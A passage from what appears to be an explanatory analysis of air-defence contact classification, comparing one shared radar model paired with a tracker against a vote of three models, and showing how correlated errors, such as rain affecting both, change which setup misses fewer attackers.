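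The tracker arrangement also copes better with the loss of the common model, because crews would still have the tracker. On its own, the tracker would misjudge about 500 of 10,000 contacts, which is poor but better than nothing. With three models in separate data centres, an outage would usually leave two working, but those two could disagree with no third to break the tie.

One common model with a tracker is therefore the best choice under these assumptions, but the countries should test whether the tracker and the model err independently before they buy. Rain, for example, might blind the tracker and cause errors in the radar model. If the tracker misjudged 25% of the contacts that are hard for the model, while still misjudging 5% overall, the crew would miss about six of the 100 hard attackers instead of two. The three-model vote, which misses 3.4, would then defend better against that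 attack, provided its models err independently on hard contacts.
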